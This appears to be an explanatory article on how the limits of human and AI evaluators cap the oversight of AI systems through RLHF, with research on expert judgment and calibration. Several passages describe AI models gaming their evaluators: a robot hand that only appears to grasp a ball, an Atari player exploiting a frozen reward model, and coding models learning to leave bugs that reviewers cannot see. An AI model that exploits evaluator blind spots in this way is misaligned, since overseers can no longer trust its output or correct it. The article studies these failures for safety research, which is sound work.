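# How the Evaluator's Ability to Perceive Quality Limits AI Oversight

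## What does it mean for the evaluator's perception to limit oversight?

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces and using those judgments to train the system, correct it or approve its output. The evaluator, or rater, may be a paid contractor, a software engineer, a scientist or another AI model. Developers have used human judgments to shape systems including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. Evaluators can act only on what they notice, which limits what oversight can achieve.

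Suppose a company's payment service sometimes hangs when the network drops, and an engineer asks a coding model for a fix. The model writes two patches (proposed changes to the code). Both retry the payment after a failure, but only one first checks whether the earlier attempt went through. With the other, the customer pays twice if the connection drops in the fraction of a second between the charge and its confirmation. The reviewer has ten minutes. Both patches look clean and pass the existing tests, so she approves them.

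Training cannot reward a difference that the evaluator does not notice. Suppose the model is trained on her verdicts, with one point for an approved patch and none for a rejected one. Both patches earn a point, so the score does not make the model more likely to write the sound one next time.

This is a narrow claim. The model might still write sound patches for some other reason, such as good habits it picked up from the code in its earlier training. The reviewer could also be careful and still miss the bug. She would probably find it if she had a day to spare and a test rig that cuts the connection on command. Perceived quality is how good an output looks to a particular evaluator with the time and tools at hand. True quality is how good it is by the standard the developers care about, whether or not anyone can see it.

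### From judgments to a reward

The usual route from judgment to training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: the system tries something, a number comes back, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Games supply the number for free. Most useful work does not, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to get it from people. They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, but the steps carry over to a model that writes code:

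1. The model produces outputs. For the robots these were video clips of one or two seconds; here they are patches.
2. A person looks at two outputs and picks the better one, marks them as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare. The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds over the average pair.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It assigns each output a score r, and the scores have to fit the choices by the rule P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Chess ratings work much the same way: the wider the gap between two players, the surer the prediction of who wins.
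4. The original model trains to raise the score that the reward model gives it. Its newer outputs go back to the raters, and the cycle continues.

The reward model saves money by reducing how much human feedback is needed. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of what their systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. The method was attractive because it let people train a system on tasks where they "can only *recognize* the desired behavior", without being able to demonstrate it. Oversight on these tasks therefore depends entirely on how well people recognize that behavior.

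The reviewer marks the two patches equally good. The 2017 method counts this verdict as half a vote for each patch, and the reward model fits that split best when P is one half, which happens exactly when r(A) = r(B). Her failure to see the bug is therefore recorded as evidence that the bug doesn't make the patch worse. If she had said the patches were impossible to compare, the pair would have been dropped from the data, which is better because the reward model wouldn't be trained on a false label. The reward model could still learn to separate the patches if other raters had caught the same sort of bug in other pairs. If no rater ever catches it, the data won't contain the distinction, however many verdicts are collected.

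### What developers want, what people score, what the reward model predicts

The word "reward" here covers three quantities that can differ: the true quality developers want, the perceived quality raters score, and the reward model's prediction of raters' scores. That prediction is the reward signal that training pushes the AI model to increase.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a simple model of the gap between true quality and the human score. A person cares about certain features of an outcome and gives each a weight. The outcome's true value is the sum of each weight times the degree to which the feature is present. The person's score uses the same weights, multiplied by the degree to which the person *believes* each feature is present. Suppose the reviewer gives 1 point for stopping the hang and 5 for never charging anyone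 twice. The sound patch does both and is worth 6, while the faulty one only stops the hang and is worth 1. The reviewer wrongly believes that the faulty patch also prevents double charges, so she scores both at 6, and the five-point difference disappears even though there is nothing wrong with her values.

Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it had a grip and gave it credit.

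The gap between the human score and the reward model's prediction is a different problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and then trained a new Atari player against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the player had found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored high. Fresh human feedback can correct this error because a person watching the game can see that the play is terrible, but it doesn't help with the robot hand if the person still watches from the same camera angle.

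When outputs are either right or wrong, two numbers describe an evaluator: the hit rate, which is the share of correct outputs the evaluator accepts, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the evaluator accepts. If a reviewer checks 80 sound patches and 20 faulty ones, and approves 76 of the sound ones and 15 of the faulty ones, her hit rate is 95% and her false-positive rate is 75%. She gets 81 of the 100 verdicts right, only one more than if she had approved every patch unread. The gap between the two rates is the signal that training can use to favor correct outputs, and that gap is zero for a bug that nobody can see in ten minutes.

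### Noise, bias and blindness

A bad false-positive rate can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is random error in a reviewer's judgments. She might approve work on Tuesday that she would have rejected on Thursday, or click the wrong button. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) attributes simple mistakes to limited time, attention or care. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the right choice. Noise costs money because it takes more labels to compensate for it, but with enough labels it averages out.

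Bias is a consistent error in one direction. For example, a reviewer might favor patches with long, confident comments regardless of what the code does, and the model then learns to write such comments. Casper and colleagues point out that raters' mistakes can be correlated, in which case hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of the bias without reducing it. Developers can try to correct for a bias they know about, but often nobody knows about it.

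The double charge is a case of blindness, the inability to see a difference at all. If a thousand reviewers had ten minutes each, all of them would approve both patches. A team that checked its labels by measuring how often raters agree would find perfect agreement and miss the problem. The reviewers would not improve with practice either if no one told them which customers paid twice, because people need such feedback to develop real skill, according to research on expert judgment. Only more time, better tools or different evaluators would help.

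When reviewers cannot see a flaw, bias can also decide their choice. If a reviewer has to pick one patch and cannot see the bug, they will choose based on the comments, and the faulty patch may well have the better comments. The model is then rewarded for the faulty patch. During training, the model loses points only for the bugs that reviewers catch, so those bugs grow rarer. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the remaining mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

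### Where the problem came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) named this problem scalable oversight, a term still in use. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the reward is based on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug scores well. In this version of the problem, the user can judge the work well given enough time. The paper explores using a small number of these careful judgments to learn which quicker checks track them.

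*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot take in enough to judge the system's behavior. Judging the system by its results might work in principle, but several years of economic growth is too long to wait for a training signal. The paper proposes having a person split a hard question into easier ones for copies of the model to answer. Its experiments used toy problems, with a hard-coded program in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up the questions that arise in real work.

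The same year, Leike and colleagues wrote that training from human evaluation assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They noted an exception for bare yes-or-no answers to hard questions, which are about as hard to check as to produce unless an explanation comes with them. They also wrote that unaided evaluators fail when the material is highly technical, like machine code, when it is too complex, or when effects show up late, as with a new gene in an ecosystem. For such cases, they suggested training AI assistants to help evaluate.

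The payment bug could be an example of either version of the problem. If a reviewer could find it with a day's work, the problem is a lack of time, as with the cleaning robot. If no reviewer at the company understands the payment network well enough to find it, more time will not help.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, has made this point repeatedly. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike showed a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises with progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around where the lines cross, and gave the example of a model that writes a whole codebase with subtle bugs in it. By January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike was more hopeful, but that hope depended on people still being able to read and understand what models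 produce. Leike called this doing alignment "on easy mode" and reported little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much effort in 2025.

Leike hopes to hand the later problem to an automated researcher of roughly human ability, whose work human researchers could still follow because it is in their own field. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that following the work is enough. Nineteenth-century physicists could follow the arguments for a luminiferous aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and widely accepted it without good evidence. Experiments eventually corrected them, but mistakes about whether an AI is safe may not be corrected in time if the first serious test is a deployment that goes wrong.

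### Ten minutes against a working week

The gap between the length of the work AI models can do and the time available to judge it has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on software tasks and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. By then, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached tasks of about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

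Reviewers' time has not grown to match the amount of code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, over about a year, the amount of code in each change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, that is roughly three times as much code per developer, and the share of changes reviewed within a day has been falling. Houck's earlier research found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, which is under three hours of a forty-hour week.

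How closely they look is harder to establish. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), a study of 77,949 merged changes, found that 62% of approvals had no written comment and that changes of over a thousand lines got a quarter of the attention per line that mid-sized ones did. Reviewsaur could benefit from this finding because it sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on what they approve, and a reviewer can read carefully without commenting. A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by another code-review vendor, also suggests limited scrutiny. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, according to Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Both sources concern people who decide what to ship, and raters who produce training data may work under different conditions. Yang, Fu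 and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that direct human evaluation becomes more expensive as models' reasoning grows longer and their tasks take more steps, which is one reason developers increasingly use automatic checks and AI judges.

### Ceiling or starting point

People who accept all of this still disagree about what follows. Some expect the supervisor's perception to be a ceiling. On this view, the model improves until the supervisor can no longer tell better output from worse, and after that more training only makes the output look better.

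The opposite view is that the evaluator's perception is only a starting point. A capable model has already learned from a great deal of correct code, and presumably from some accounts of customers being charged twice, so a modest number of approvals might be enough to direct it toward a concept of correctness it already has. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that systems that had learned concepts close to human intentions might need much less feedback.

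Argument alone cannot settle which rule a model will learn from the reviewer's judgments of the payment patches. "Write correct code" and "write code that this reviewer approves" agree on every patch she judges correctly. They differ on the double charge, where her approvals fit the second rule better. A model could still learn to write correct code if that rule is simpler for it to learn and her mistakes look random. If her mistakes are systematic, learning to predict them can earn the model more reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) took some experiments in which small models supervise larger ones as evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that people differ from small models and that the inference is an analogy.

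## When can an expert's judgment be trusted?

There is more direct evidence about human evaluators. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well professionals judge, and for decades their results seemed to conflict. Some found firefighters and nurses who judged correctly within seconds but could not say how they knew, while others found confident clinicians who were less accurate than a simple formula.

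*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when to expect experts' intuition to be skilled and when to expect it to go wrong. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the skill of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, though their attitudes toward experts still differed.

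### Chess masters, fire crews and nurses

The research on skill began with chess. In the 1940s, de Groot found that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. Chase and Simon later estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe the test behind this idea in *Expertise in Decision Making*. After a glance at a position from a real game, a master can recall it much better than a novice can, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. It therefore comes from having seen a great many games rather than from a better memory in general.

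Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually came up with one plan, rather than choosing between two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined how the plan would work in the building in front of them, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the first.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out babies who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them, one at a time, and listed the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training program.

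### Confident and wrong

Research skeptical of expert judgment goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from grades to violent behavior. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

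Kahneman read the book in 1955, while assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. After each interview, he was convinced that he knew the candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He was still just as confident about the next candidate, which was an early sign that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

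Technical training did not prevent poor intuitive judgments either. In Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, said how large a sample they would use in various experiments. They answered from intuition and chose badly, even though they knew the rules that would have given them the right answer.

### Intuition as recognition

Klein and Kahneman both accepted the account of skilled intuition given by Herbert Simon, who had worked on the chess studies. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", Simon wrote. On this account, a nurse uses the same kind of recognition to sense that a baby is ill as she does to notice that a friend looks tired.

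Kahneman and Klein derived two conditions from this. The first is that the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to the outcome. This property is usually called environment validity. There are very likely warning signs before a building collapses, but there are probably no public signs that a stock is about to rise, because traders who saw them would already have bought the stock and pushed up the price. Without valid cues, no amount of talent or practice will help, because there is nothing to recognize.

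The second condition is that the person has had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Remembering many past cases helps little if the expert never found out how they ended.

Neither condition requires certainty. Poker has high validity in this sense, since a good player reliably finds better bets even though many of them lose. The expert also doesn't need to be able to name the cues, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

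The amount of practice needed varies a lot. Larrick and Feiler point out that the familiar figure of 10,000 hours comes from people who had already reached the top, so it may not apply to a person of ordinary talent. Some chess grandmasters needed only about 3,000 hours. The kind of practice also matters, since a doctor who sees only easy cases for 10,000 hours stops improving.

The engineer who approved the payment patch could have twenty years of experience and still fail the second condition. The faulty patch does contain a valid cue, since no line checks whether the first charge went through. But if the complaints arrive six months later and go to customer service, she won't connect them with the code.

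### Feedback that misleads

Misleading feedback can be worse than missing feedback, which leaves people unskilled. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "wicked" when they tend to teach people the wrong intuitions. His best example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them typhoid. Because his predictions kept coming true, his record made him look like an excellent diagnostician. More practice would have made him more confident and infected more patients.

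The story is an anecdote, but milder versions of the problem are common. Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" for any setting where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. A manager learns how the people she hired turned out but almost never learns about the ones she rejected. If she prefers graduates of famous universities, she can't find out whether that preference helps. A shopkeeper with unsold stock knows exactly what demand was, but one who sold out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. In experiments on this problem, people underestimated demand even when they had training in supply chains and a financial incentive to be accurate. Weather forecasters get much better feedback, because they predict rain every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right.

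A reviewer who approves or rejects work gets incomplete feedback, much like a hiring manager who rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. If she rejects a patch, she rarely sees what it would have done in use. If she approves it, she hears only about the failures that somebody notices and traces back to it. The feedback can also mislead her. If the only test of her verdict is whether other reviewers agree, and all of them were impressed by the same tidy comments, their wrong approvals will seem to confirm one another.

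### Livestock judges and stockbrokers

Shanteau looked for an explanation in the task instead of the expert before Kahneman and Klein did. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that the two groups of researchers disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work. Researchers who were critical of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had concentrated on subjects like physics, where the material is stable.

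Shanteau's review of the evidence found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The second group has more social prestige than one might like. Shanteau then compared the work itself:

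| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it changes while they judge it |
| they judge objects | they judge behavior |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people accept that some errors will happen | people expect very few errors |
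| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is not available |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem comes apart into smaller ones | it has to be judged whole |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Several rows are versions of the two conditions. Predictability is close to environment validity, and repetition and feedback let people learn. Other rows go beyond the two conditions. If a problem can be split into parts, an expert can check each part instead of trusting an overall impression. The double charge is hard to catch partly because it can't be split this way. The retry and the payment call are each fine on their own, and the customer loses money because of how they interact.

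The table summarizes past studies, and it can't show which feature makes expert judgment reliable, because fields like grain inspection and psychiatry differ in nearly every row. Some features may also be more a result of expertise than a cause of it, since people build decision aids for problems they already understand. The broad pattern has held up, though. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which pooled studies comparing people's judgments with known outcomes, found that accuracy clearly varies across domains. It also found that studies that don't correct for measurement error underestimate judges' accuracy.

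### The auditor's two skills

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein called this "fractionated expertise" and thought it was the norm. An auditor may be very good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (the money customers owe a company) but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. The two conditions suggest why. Auditors can repeatedly compare invoices with payments and get a clear answer. Fraud is rarer, the people committing it try to make everything look normal, and an auditor who misses it may never find out.

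The auditor example rests on a personal communication from Shanteau, which is weak evidence, but other research is consistent with it. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, noted that earlier studies of auditors' experience had given mixed results. She explained this by arguing that an audit judgment has several components, such as choosing which cues to look at, and that knowledge of the specific task may help with some more than others.

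Experts' skill can also depend heavily on a problem looking familiar. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, professionals did a task with exactly the same logic as one they were good at, but in an unfamiliar setting, and their performance fell sharply. They had apparently learned to respond to the usual cues without learning the underlying principle. Being good at a task also does not guarantee being good at judging it. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, found that high skill can make competition judges less accurate.

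"Is she an expert?" is too coarse a question to ask about an evaluator. A programmer may be excellent at spotting a badly structured function but poor at spotting a race between two network messages. She can't tell from experience where her skill ends, and her colleagues can't easily tell either.

### Formulas against clinicians

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended Meehl's comparison from 20 studies to 136, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The studies compared human judgment with "mechanical" prediction, meaning any fixed procedure for turning the data into an answer. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate.

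Kahneman and Klein thought admirers of formulas go too far when they take these numbers as proof that experts are inept, as they often do. The review covered human health and behavior and left out subjects such as weather, so most of its tasks were noisy or very complex. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the experts. The studies found no cases in which a formula used a strong, obvious cue that clinicians had overlooked. People are good at finding strong cues if they get decent feedback, but formulas do better with weak ones because statistics can detect a faint pattern in hundreds of cases and a formula then applies it the same way every time.

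Formulas also do better than people at the other extreme, where the right answer is nearly always clear and the main danger is that a person will stop paying attention. This is why airport trains are automated.

Developers can replace a doubtful evaluator with a formula only if someone knows which variables matter, there are plenty of similar past cases, and conditions don't change much. Above all, they need a reliable record of what the right answers were. Formulas replaced loan officers because banks have records of who repaid, but there is no such record of whether a new research plan was a good one.

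### A model of the judge

Researchers can build a formula without knowing any right answers. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this method on data that Meehl had collected. In that data, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patients' personality test profiles. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis, roughly half of psychosis and half of neurosis.

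Goldberg then did the following for each psychologist:

1. He took the psychologist's own ratings and found the weights on the 11 test scores that best reproduced them. The patients' actual diagnoses played no part in this.
2. He used those weights to calculate a new rating for every patient.
3. He checked both sets of ratings, the psychologist's and the model's, against the diagnoses.

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 cases (86%). Goldberg also built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, to check that the result wasn't just due to testing the model on the same patients used to build it. The model was still more accurate in 72% of these comparisons.

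The gain was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless, and the typical model's ratings had a correlation of 0.31. But any gain at all is odd, since everything in the model came from the psychologist.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, bored and distracted, and give different answers to the same case on different days. The model extracts the person's usual policy and applies it every time. Goldberg used an equation that separates the parts:

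accuracy of the judge = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

accuracy of the model = G × R<sub>e</sub>

R<sub>e</sub> is how well the best possible set of weights predicts the diagnosis, so it measures how much anyone can learn from the test scores by adding them up. G is how closely the judge's weights match the best ones. R<sub>s</sub> is how well the model predicts the judge, and it falls when the judge is inconsistent. C covers whatever the judge picks up that simple weights can't express, such as a combination of scores that is more informative than the same scores added separately.

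For the typical psychologist, R<sub>e</sub> was 0.46, G was 0.68, R<sub>s</sub> was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is the sum of about 0.24 from the first term and 0.05 from the second, which is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The psychologists had some insight that the model did not capture, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by slightly more than this insight raised it.

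The method achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Perfect weights would have given 0.46, but the typical model reached 0.31. The remaining gap of 0.15, which comes from giving the test scores the wrong weights, is about five times the 0.03 that the model gained over the psychologist. A model of a judge consistently repeats the judge's misconceptions. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if several judges share a mistaken idea of what some piece of information is worth, a model built from their decisions will reproduce the mistake.

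Averaging people's judgments helps with some of this. The pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model, and a model of the pooled ratings did no better (0.33). But pooling raised G, the match between the weights used and the best weights, only from 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the error in the weights was apparently common to the group. A simple formula that added and subtracted five of the test scores reached 0.44.

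This was one task, and a somewhat artificial one, since a psychologist would normally talk to the patient. The "right answers" were themselves diagnoses, which can be wrong. But when Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) pooled the later studies in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, they again found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges. The models' advantage was larger in studies that had an objective standard of correctness.

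A reward model in RLHF is also a model of the judge, and developers usually have no record of which outputs were actually good. The reward model can judge better than any of its raters when their errors are random, as Goldberg's models did, but it will repeat the mistakes they share. Because modern reward models are large neural networks rather than sets of 11 weights, they can learn subtler parts of a rater's judgment, including subtler mistakes.

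### Finding out whether the cues are valid

The two conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. When Philip Tetlock began a large study of long-term political and economic forecasts, it was not obvious how well the experts would do. Fifteen years later, they had proved no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. They may well be right, but if we infer whether the cues were valid from whether the experts succeeded, the theory fits any result and can't be used to predict one.

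The way around this is to measure predictability separately from the expert, as Goldberg did with R<sub>e</sub>. Even then, the result reflects only the cues and methods people have now, so a task that looks hopeless may become predictable once someone finds the right thing to measure. In the late 1970s, most people in the field accepted that psychiatrists and psychologists could not tell which of their patients would become violent. By the time of *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), the field had rejected that claim, and a range of methods predicted violence consistently.

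Validity can also change with the question asked. Larrick and Feiler say that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's stock is worth today, because earnings and the market's usual ratio of price to earnings are good cues. The same cues are nearly useless for predicting whether the price will go up, because the price already reflects them. Similarly, a code reviewer could be reliable at judging whether a patch passes the tests but hopeless at predicting whether it will cause trouble next year.

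### Who counts as an expert

Kahneman and Klein acknowledge another weakness in much of the research favorable to expert judgment. Researchers often identified experts by asking their colleagues. A fire captain, for example, counted as an expert if others said that a fire would have spread less had he been there. This method is reasonable when colleagues can see the results, as they can with a fire, but much less so in fields where they can't, which is where it would be most useful to know who is good.

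An expert's reputation depends on things other than accuracy. In three of the workshops that *Expert Status and Performance* covers, peers' expectations of how well someone would perform had a correlation of about 0.5 with that person's years of experience and 0.68 to 0.85 with the person's self-rating.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* analyzed estimates from 76 people, most of whom had given expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef before. That experience made no clear difference to their actual performance, nor did their age, their type of employer or whether they had the title of Dr. or Prof. People who had published a report or paper showed some sign of judging their own uncertainty better.

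Years on the job are an especially poor guide to an expert's accuracy. A 1991 review by Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, which Hambrick (1998) summarizes, found that training often improves prediction but further experience often doesn't. Full-time radiologists, for instance, were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. A more recent study, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, similarly found that accuracy was highest, at 85%, among people with a relevant formal qualification, and that work experience made no significant difference.

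Larrick and Feiler therefore prefer a stricter definition, in which an expert is someone whose superior performance can be reproduced. Fluent, consistent reasoning and the respect of peers are not enough, since an astrologer can have all of these. Choosing evaluators by this standard requires giving them cases with known answers and counting how many they get right, but for the hardest work there may be no known answers.

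### Quick impressions and slow checks

Kahneman and Klein were asking about intuition, but a careful evaluator can also check her intuitions by reasoning. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people immediately think of 10 cents. It takes a few seconds to see that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. People can find the mistake by doing the sum, without years of practice. Even so, about half the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

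The second condition applies mainly to quick impressions. Somebody who can calculate, run an experiment or look things up doesn't need a memory full of similar cases. People can also learn from others' experience, which Larrick and Feiler think is missing from accounts of expertise that consider only the individual. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone, and most people have learned to avoid certain mushrooms without trying them first. But a profession can also pass on mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

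Slowing down can make experts' judgment worse. In one experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list first helped trainees but made experienced family doctors and dermatologists do worse. The experienced doctors already knew where to look, and the list drew their attention to details that didn't matter.

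The first condition is harder to do without. Tetlock's forecasters could think for as long as they liked, but it didn't help, because they could observe nothing that predicted what would happen. Slow analysis works only if some observation would differ between good work and bad. For the payment patch, the test that cuts the connection on command provides that observation, so a reviewer who runs it doesn't need any intuition about payment code.

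## Do evaluators know when they cannot tell good from bad?

A reviewer will run that test only if she suspects that reading the code isn't enough. Her doubt also makes a missed bug much less harmful. Suppose she approves the payment patch but adds that she isn't sure what happens when the connection drops. A colleague can then investigate, or the developers can leave her verdict out of the training data. If she approves the patch with full confidence, nobody has a reason to look again, and training rewards the model for the faulty patch.

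### Scoring a grader's confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A grader is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the outputs she gives a 70% chance of being correct are correct, and the same holds for every other probability she uses.

The usual way to score such probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a grader who always says 50% gets 0.25.

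Suppose two graders judge the same 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct.

- Grader A says 70% for every output. Her score is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21.
- Grader B says 90% for 60 of the outputs, of which 54 are correct, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are correct. Her score is (54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.15.

Both graders are perfectly calibrated, but only B separates good outputs from bad ones. A could have been this well calibrated without reading the outputs if she knew that about 70% are usually correct.

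In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into parts that show this difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating them starts with grouping the outputs by the probability the grader gave. Reliability is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of outputs in the group that were correct. Despite the name, a low number is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share correct and the overall share correct. Uncertainty is the overall share correct times the share wrong, which depends on the outputs and not on the grader.

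For both graders, reliability is 0 and uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A has only one group, so her resolution is 0. B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06, which lowers her score to 0.15.

Bad calibration is often easier to repair than a lack of resolution. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident whenever they are right and 99% confident whenever they are wrong. These numbers are terribly calibrated, but anyone who knows the pattern can read "99%" as "wrong" and tell every right answer from every wrong one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that rescaling the numbers afterwards can often correct calibration, but rescaling A's 70% would not identify the 30 wrong outputs.

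Rescaling requires some outputs with known answers, and these should resemble the outputs the grader will judge next. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that earlier studies of AI judges had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task also works on another.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1977, Murphy and Robert Winkler published an analysis of almost 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained close to 30% of the time, and their other probabilities were about as accurate.

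Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Doctors at a clinic estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough, and chest X-rays then showed who had it. When the doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, only about a fifth of the patients had pneumonia.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors. The forecasters stated probabilities every working day, which doctors rarely do. A doctor may also prefer to overestimate the chance of pneumonia because missing it is worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence can be the best policy when some errors are worse than others. Raters could also have reasons to sound certain, for instance if their employer treats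 "unsure" as unfinished work.

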